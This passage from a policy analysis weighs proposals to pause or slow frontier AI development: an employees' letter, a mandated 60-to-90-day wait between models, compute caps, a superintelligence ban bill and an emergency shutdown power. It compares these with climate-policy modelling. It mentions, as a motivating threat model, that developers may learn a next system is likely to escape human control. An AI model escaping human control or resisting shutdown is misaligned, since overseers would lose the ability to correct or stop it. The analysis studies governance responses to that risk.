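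| The pause comes too early | Small trials now, and a written trigger for a full pause | Officials may recognise the trigger too late |
| A warning precedes a quiet period | Forecasts that give probabilities instead of predicting a disaster by a set date | The public may ignore the probabilities |
| Opponents see a plot by leading companies | Limits that spare small developers, and published safety research | Published methods may help rivals |
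| The pause never ends | An expiry date, with written conditions for an earlier restart | The pause may expire while the danger remains |
| The control apparatus outlives the pause | Monitoring of large data centres only, with powers that expire too | Better algorithms may make this monitoring inadequate |

Carlsmith suggests expiry clauses, transparency requirements and a division of powers among several independent bodies. Within a country, the agency that approves AI systems also need not be one that builds them, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. These measures would limit what any one agency could do with its control over AI.

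With an expiry date, the pause ends unless officials publicly decide to extend it. If each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, a pause would have a 17% chance of lasting nine years with one-year terms and a 64% chance with three-year terms. Short terms make a permanent ban unlikely, but they also make Bostrom's 9.4-year wait hard to complete.

Conditions for an earlier restart are harder to write. If the condition is a single test score, companies would be tempted to train for the test. If it is a vague promise to wait until AI is safe, the restart could be postponed endlessly. Carlsmith recommends standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that officials can adjust if unapproved projects are catching up.

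A government could combine the two by asking at each renewal how much the last year of research had reduced the danger, and whether another year would reduce it enough to be worthwhile. METR's reviews suggest that assessors may be unable to give a reliable number. Officials could then look at cruder evidence, such as whether known kinds of failure had become rarer in stronger models. The law should also state what happens if that evidence is unclear. Ending the pause in that case would increase the risk of a catastrophe, but continuing it would increase the risk that it becomes a ban nobody chose.

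## What can policymakers take from the models today?

The main American proposals for slowing AI are a letter asking for the means to do it, a plan to wait two or three months between model generations, a think tank's advice to set thresholds, and a bill for a permanent ban. None of them came from an optimal-pause model, but each depends on something that had to be assumed in those models too, such as how fast safety research works or how soon a rival would catch up.

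### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause now.

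The request assumes that no company or country will slow down alone, because its rivals would pull ahead. The models support this assumption, since leads of a few months are too short for most of the pauses that are optimal in them. The letter gives no length or threshold that could be checked with a model.

IFP complains that the letter doesn't justify its claims and that its request could cover many different policies. IFP does find some support for the signatories' premise that companies may be close to automating AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. It is less clear that partial automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests suggest that it is, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August.

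The difference between 2028 and 2032 matters to legislators. If an enforceable rule takes four to six years, work that began in 2026 would produce one between 2030 and 2032, which might be just in time for 2032 but at least two years too late for 2028.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November plan is more specific. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

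Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Two groups quickly estimated what the waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays to two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence:

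| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new generation. The total delay is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

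In September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about four months. Even a year or two would be enough only if safety research is fast. Two years of research would remove 19% of the risk at Bostrom's rate of 10% a year, and 87% of the hazard at Gan's fitted rate.

If research removes 10% of the risk a year, four months of it removes less than 4%. At Gan's rate, four months removes about 30%. If we count only lives, a four-month delay must lower the chance of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to make up for the deaths in the meantime. Even at the slower rate, research achieves that if the risk is above about 7%. The models therefore give some support to a short wait, but not to 60 or 90 days in particular. The closest match is the 3.6-month pause in Bostrom's late-pause model, but its length comes from an assumption,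 and it would delay deployment as well.

In Gan's results, when a rival kept racing, letting companies use only older models for AI research made the world less safe than having no such rule. Supporters of a waiting period therefore need some reason to think that Chinese developers would slow down too.

Most published criticism of Amodei's plan is that it does too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks that the driver should stop, and that Amodei's proposal amounts to slowing to about 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that competent work and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe.

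Others distrust the call for a slowdown because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside the company received the appeal coolly.

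A California bill would write into law both the waiting period and a cap on the share of compute that large developers may spend on AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that both rules would start in April 2027, but that the bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank. Their group has advised one of the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, but they see a serious loophole. Models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations are exempt, and algorithms may already have improved so much that a new model below that limit can beat the older, larger ones the rule would allow. If so, even a long wait would achieve little.

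### If-then thresholds

IFP wants the government to prepare for pacing without yet deciding whether to do it. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute out of that research. Those staff and compute could instead go toward spreading existing AI more widely or making AI and society safer.

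IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests AI models. It recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. It doesn't claim that AI research has reached the point where such measures are justified.

This rule resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit because it tightens as the evidence changes. Their proof supports this general design but doesn't include a numerical threshold. It also assumes that the regulator can learn how dangerous the technology is, which METR has found hard even with private data. Partly for this reason, Lifland's group objects to capability thresholds and prefers to cap compute, which a regulator can count.

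Gan's model also suggests that the benefit of a pause depends heavily on where the freed compute goes. With a rival racing, a one-year pause did far more good when the leader moved its research compute to safety than when all the compute served customers. IFP treats both wider use and safety research as acceptable. If the danger is loss of control, a company that chose wider use would satisfy the policy but lose most of the benefit. Gan leaves out the defences that society could build with more AI, so the difference between the two uses may be smaller for dangers such as cyberattacks.

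### A permanent ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

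Bostrom's now-or-never comparison favours a permanent ban only at extreme risks, while Jones's favours one at much lower risks. Neither comparison includes the option of waiting. When waiting is possible, the case for a permanent ban mostly supports a long pause instead. One of the bill's supporters, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. For risks between 50% and 99%, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about nine to sixteen years if safety progress is 10% a year.

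The bill's temporary pause has no fixed length, because it depends on how quickly the government can set up a department and write rules. If that took more than six to twelve months, foreign developers could catch up before the rules were ready, so the plan depends on agreements with other countries, which the bill calls for but cannot require.

Its definition of superintelligence is also unusually broad, because it covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a wide range of tasks, not only those that far surpass them. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI systems that people already use.

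### What happened to the social cost of carbon

Governments have some experience of making policy with models whose inputs nobody can measure well. One example is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate it with integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the climate and the economy. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. In these models, an extra tonne warms the planet slightly, a damage function converts the warming into lost income, and a discount rate converts centuries of losses into a single present value.

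In 2008 a US federal appeals court ruled that regulators could not treat the benefit of lower emissions as zero merely because estimates of it varied. Partly as a result, American agencies adopted a dollar figure for the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, and in 2010 a government working group set its central value at $21. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and gave less weight to the future, which cut the figure to as little as $1. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190, using a discount rate of 2%. A rate of 2.5% would have given $120, and a rate of 1.5% would have given $340. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the figure except where the law required it.

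The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that economic models of climate change are close to useless for setting policy. He wrote that modellers choose the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models can't be used to estimate the chance of a climate catastrophe, which matters most. In his view, they make personal opinion look scientifically precise. Pindyck supports a carbon tax, but thinks economists should base it on experts' judgments about the worst outcomes and admit that they are judgments.

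Other economists, including John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, have defended the models. An agency that must weigh costs against benefits needs some figure for the harm, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. With a published model, critics can at least see which assumption produced the result and change it. Defenders also value the models for comparing policies and identifying which uncertainties matter, even when the dollar figure is doubtful.

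Pindyck's objections apply more strongly to models of AI pauses than to climate-economy models. Climate economists have improved their damage functions by measuring how heat affects harvests and deaths, but there is no sample of AI catastrophes to study. Jones says openly that his risk figures are made up, and Bostrom's late pause follows from his assumption of a burst of progress.

The defenders' point about zero applies here too, because a legislature that passes no rule has still chosen a delay of zero days. California's legislators will have to fill in the blanks in their bill, and using a model can make them state their reasons. But the history of the carbon figure suggests that a single official number for the best pause would change with each administration, because a new government can pick a different discount rate.

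### Choosing without agreed odds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed another approach for problems like these. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers can't agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. Calculating the best policy then helps little, because each of them would get a different answer.

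In 2003, the RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out an alternative called robust decision-making. Analysts start with a few candidate policies and run each through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding how likely each future is. They record how far each policy falls short of the best one in each future, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it to cope with them. The US government used this approach in a 2012 study of the Colorado River to find which combinations of drought and demand would leave the river's users short of water.

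A small version for AI pauses can use Bostrom's timing formula. The table shows how five fixed waits perform in five possible worlds. Each figure is the life expectancy under that wait, as a share of the highest life expectancy any wait could achieve in that world.

| Wait | Risk 5%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 1% | Risk 50%, progress 10% | Risk 50%, progress 50% | Risk 95%, progress 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
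| None | 100% | 100% | 77% | 57% | 32% |
| 2 years | 96% | 97% | 87% | 95% | 43% |
| 5 years | 91% | 93% | 96% | 99% | 57% |
| 10 years | 81% | 87% | 100% | 89% | 75% |
| 20 years | 65% | 74% | 89% | 70% | 94% |

The best wait in these worlds ranges from none to 31 years, so people who disagree about the inputs won't agree on the best date. They might still agree on a five-year wait, which achieves at least 91% of the maximum in the first four worlds. Launching at once is best in two worlds but does very badly in the others.

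This method also requires judgment. In the fifth world, a five-year wait achieves only 57%, and someone who takes that world seriously would prefer ten years. The result also depends on how we measure losses. If we count years of life instead of shares, waits of two and five years are about equally good, with a worst loss of about 125 years, while a ten-year wait can lose 250. All five worlds leave out rivals and future generations. A proper analysis would include both, and would test policies that change with the evidence, which usually work better than a fixed date when something unexpected happens.

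### Lengths, limits and measurements

Policymakers could use the pause models to compute how long to pause, to find sets of promises that no government could keep at the same time, or to decide what to measure. The models are better at some of these tasks than others.

The models get the most attention for computing how long a pause should last, but the examples give little reason to trust those lengths. Bostrom's 9.4-year wait grows to 38 years for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and correcting Houlden's code changed some of his answers from no pause to a pause.

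Predicting how much delay a given rule would cause is a narrower and more promising version of this task. The estimates for Amodei's waiting period do this, and others can then decide how much delay is worthwhile. Such predictions also depend on uncertain inputs, but people will be able to compare them with what happens. California's legislators could use them to see whether the number they write in the blank would cause a delay of weeks or months.

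The models are better at ruling policies out. Gan's bound, for example, shows when a government can't promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline, and it hardly changes with the ceiling or with estimates of the overall risk. Applying the bound takes only a rough estimate of how productive safety research is, because a result that rules something out is wrong only if the true value is on the other side of a threshold.

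The same method helps with the dispute between Amodei and Lifland. Amodei writes that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small", and he puts little emphasis on international agreements. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Suppose "very small" means cutting the hazard of a given model to a tenth. At Gan's fitted productivity, this takes about 27 months if safety research gets 5% of compute, and just under 10 months if it gets all of it. At Bostrom's 10% a year, the same cut takes 22 years. If a rival needs six to twelve months to catch up, the United States could keep Amodei's promise on its own only if safety research is as fast as Gan's fitted value and companies give it nearly all their compute for most of a year. Amodei's plan doesn't include this shift of compute. Lifland could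 be wrong only if safety research is much faster than either model assumes, or if companies can keep reducing the risk substantially while they develop stronger models.

The models may be most useful for deciding what to measure. A measurement is worth paying for if a plausible result would change the decision, and anyone can find out by changing one input at a time:

| Unknown | What changes | Worth measuring? |
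|---|---|---|
| How long people would live after a successful launch | Raising 1,400 years to infinity shortens Bostrom's wait from 9.4 years to 9.1 | No |
| How productive safety research is | Below 0.57 of Gan's fitted value, a ceiling and a deadline can't both hold; at 0.69, a known rule satisfies both | Yes, even roughly |
| How much a rival learns by copying the leader | A country may be able to pause alone for six months or for a year | Yes |
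| How soon inspectors would discover a secret programme | A treaty needs discovery within 31 months at first, but within 15 months two years later | Yes, before signing |

These conclusions also depend on the model, and a model can't show how much something it leaves out matters. But a mistake here would do much less harm than a mistake about the length of a pause. A government that paid for an unnecessary study would have wasted some money, but could still change its mind about everything else.

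Some of the proposals would help with these measurements. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute and to disclose incidents that arise from automated research. Together, these disclosures could show how much safety research a company did and whether serious failures became rarer afterwards, a first step towards measuring how productive that research was. Safety researchers would still need to check whether methods that work on one model also work on the next, stronger one.

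### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith distinguishes slowing AI development from developing the ability to slow it, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks the case for developing that ability is strong even for people who would not use it today. Safety research takes time, and at some stage developers may learn that their next system is likely to escape human control. If nobody can stop them at that point, the evidence comes too late to help. He argues that anyone who accepts that this could happen, but opposes any serious restraint, is in effect planning for humanity to die if it does.

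He is more hopeful about brakes within a country than between countries. Governments already require detailed proof of safety for nuclear power and commercial flight, and he thinks companies that risk everyone's lives should have to provide at least as much. He also thinks brakes would be worth building even if their success were limited or temporary.

Several of the proposals would put in place parts of what a pause would need. IFP wants the government and industry to develop verification technology together, offer prizes for it, and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully check. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Even Anthropic's 14-day wait, which would delay little by itself, gives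 a company practice in keeping a new model out of its own research.

The main objection is that a power to stop dangerous AI could also be used to stop a competitor, a critic or a company that has fallen out with the president. Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power over AI in a few hands. IFP raises the same concern, and one of its five tests for any new policy is whether it avoids creating "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused".

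The US government gave some reason for concern in the summer of 2026, when it held back some frontier models and released others, in Nolan's words, "with few rules or transparency". Amodei would guard against arbitrary decisions with a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports a power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

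A calculation with invented numbers shows how even a small chance of misuse could cancel the benefit of being able to pause AI development. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that evidence will someday justify a pause, and that such a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by eight percentage points. The ability to pause then lowers the risk by 1.6 points on average. If misuse of the power to pause would raise the risk by 20 points, for instance by handing AI to one reckless group, an 8% chance of misuse would cancel that benefit.

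The power to order a shutdown is far easier to abuse than equipment that confirms a data centre is idle. That equipment does not give anyone the power to close the data centre, and it would also help enforce export controls. Legislators could fund verification and measurement now, and grant the power to stop a company only with a written trigger, court review and an expiry date. They would have to settle those terms well before an emergency, because a government could most easily take the power without them during one.
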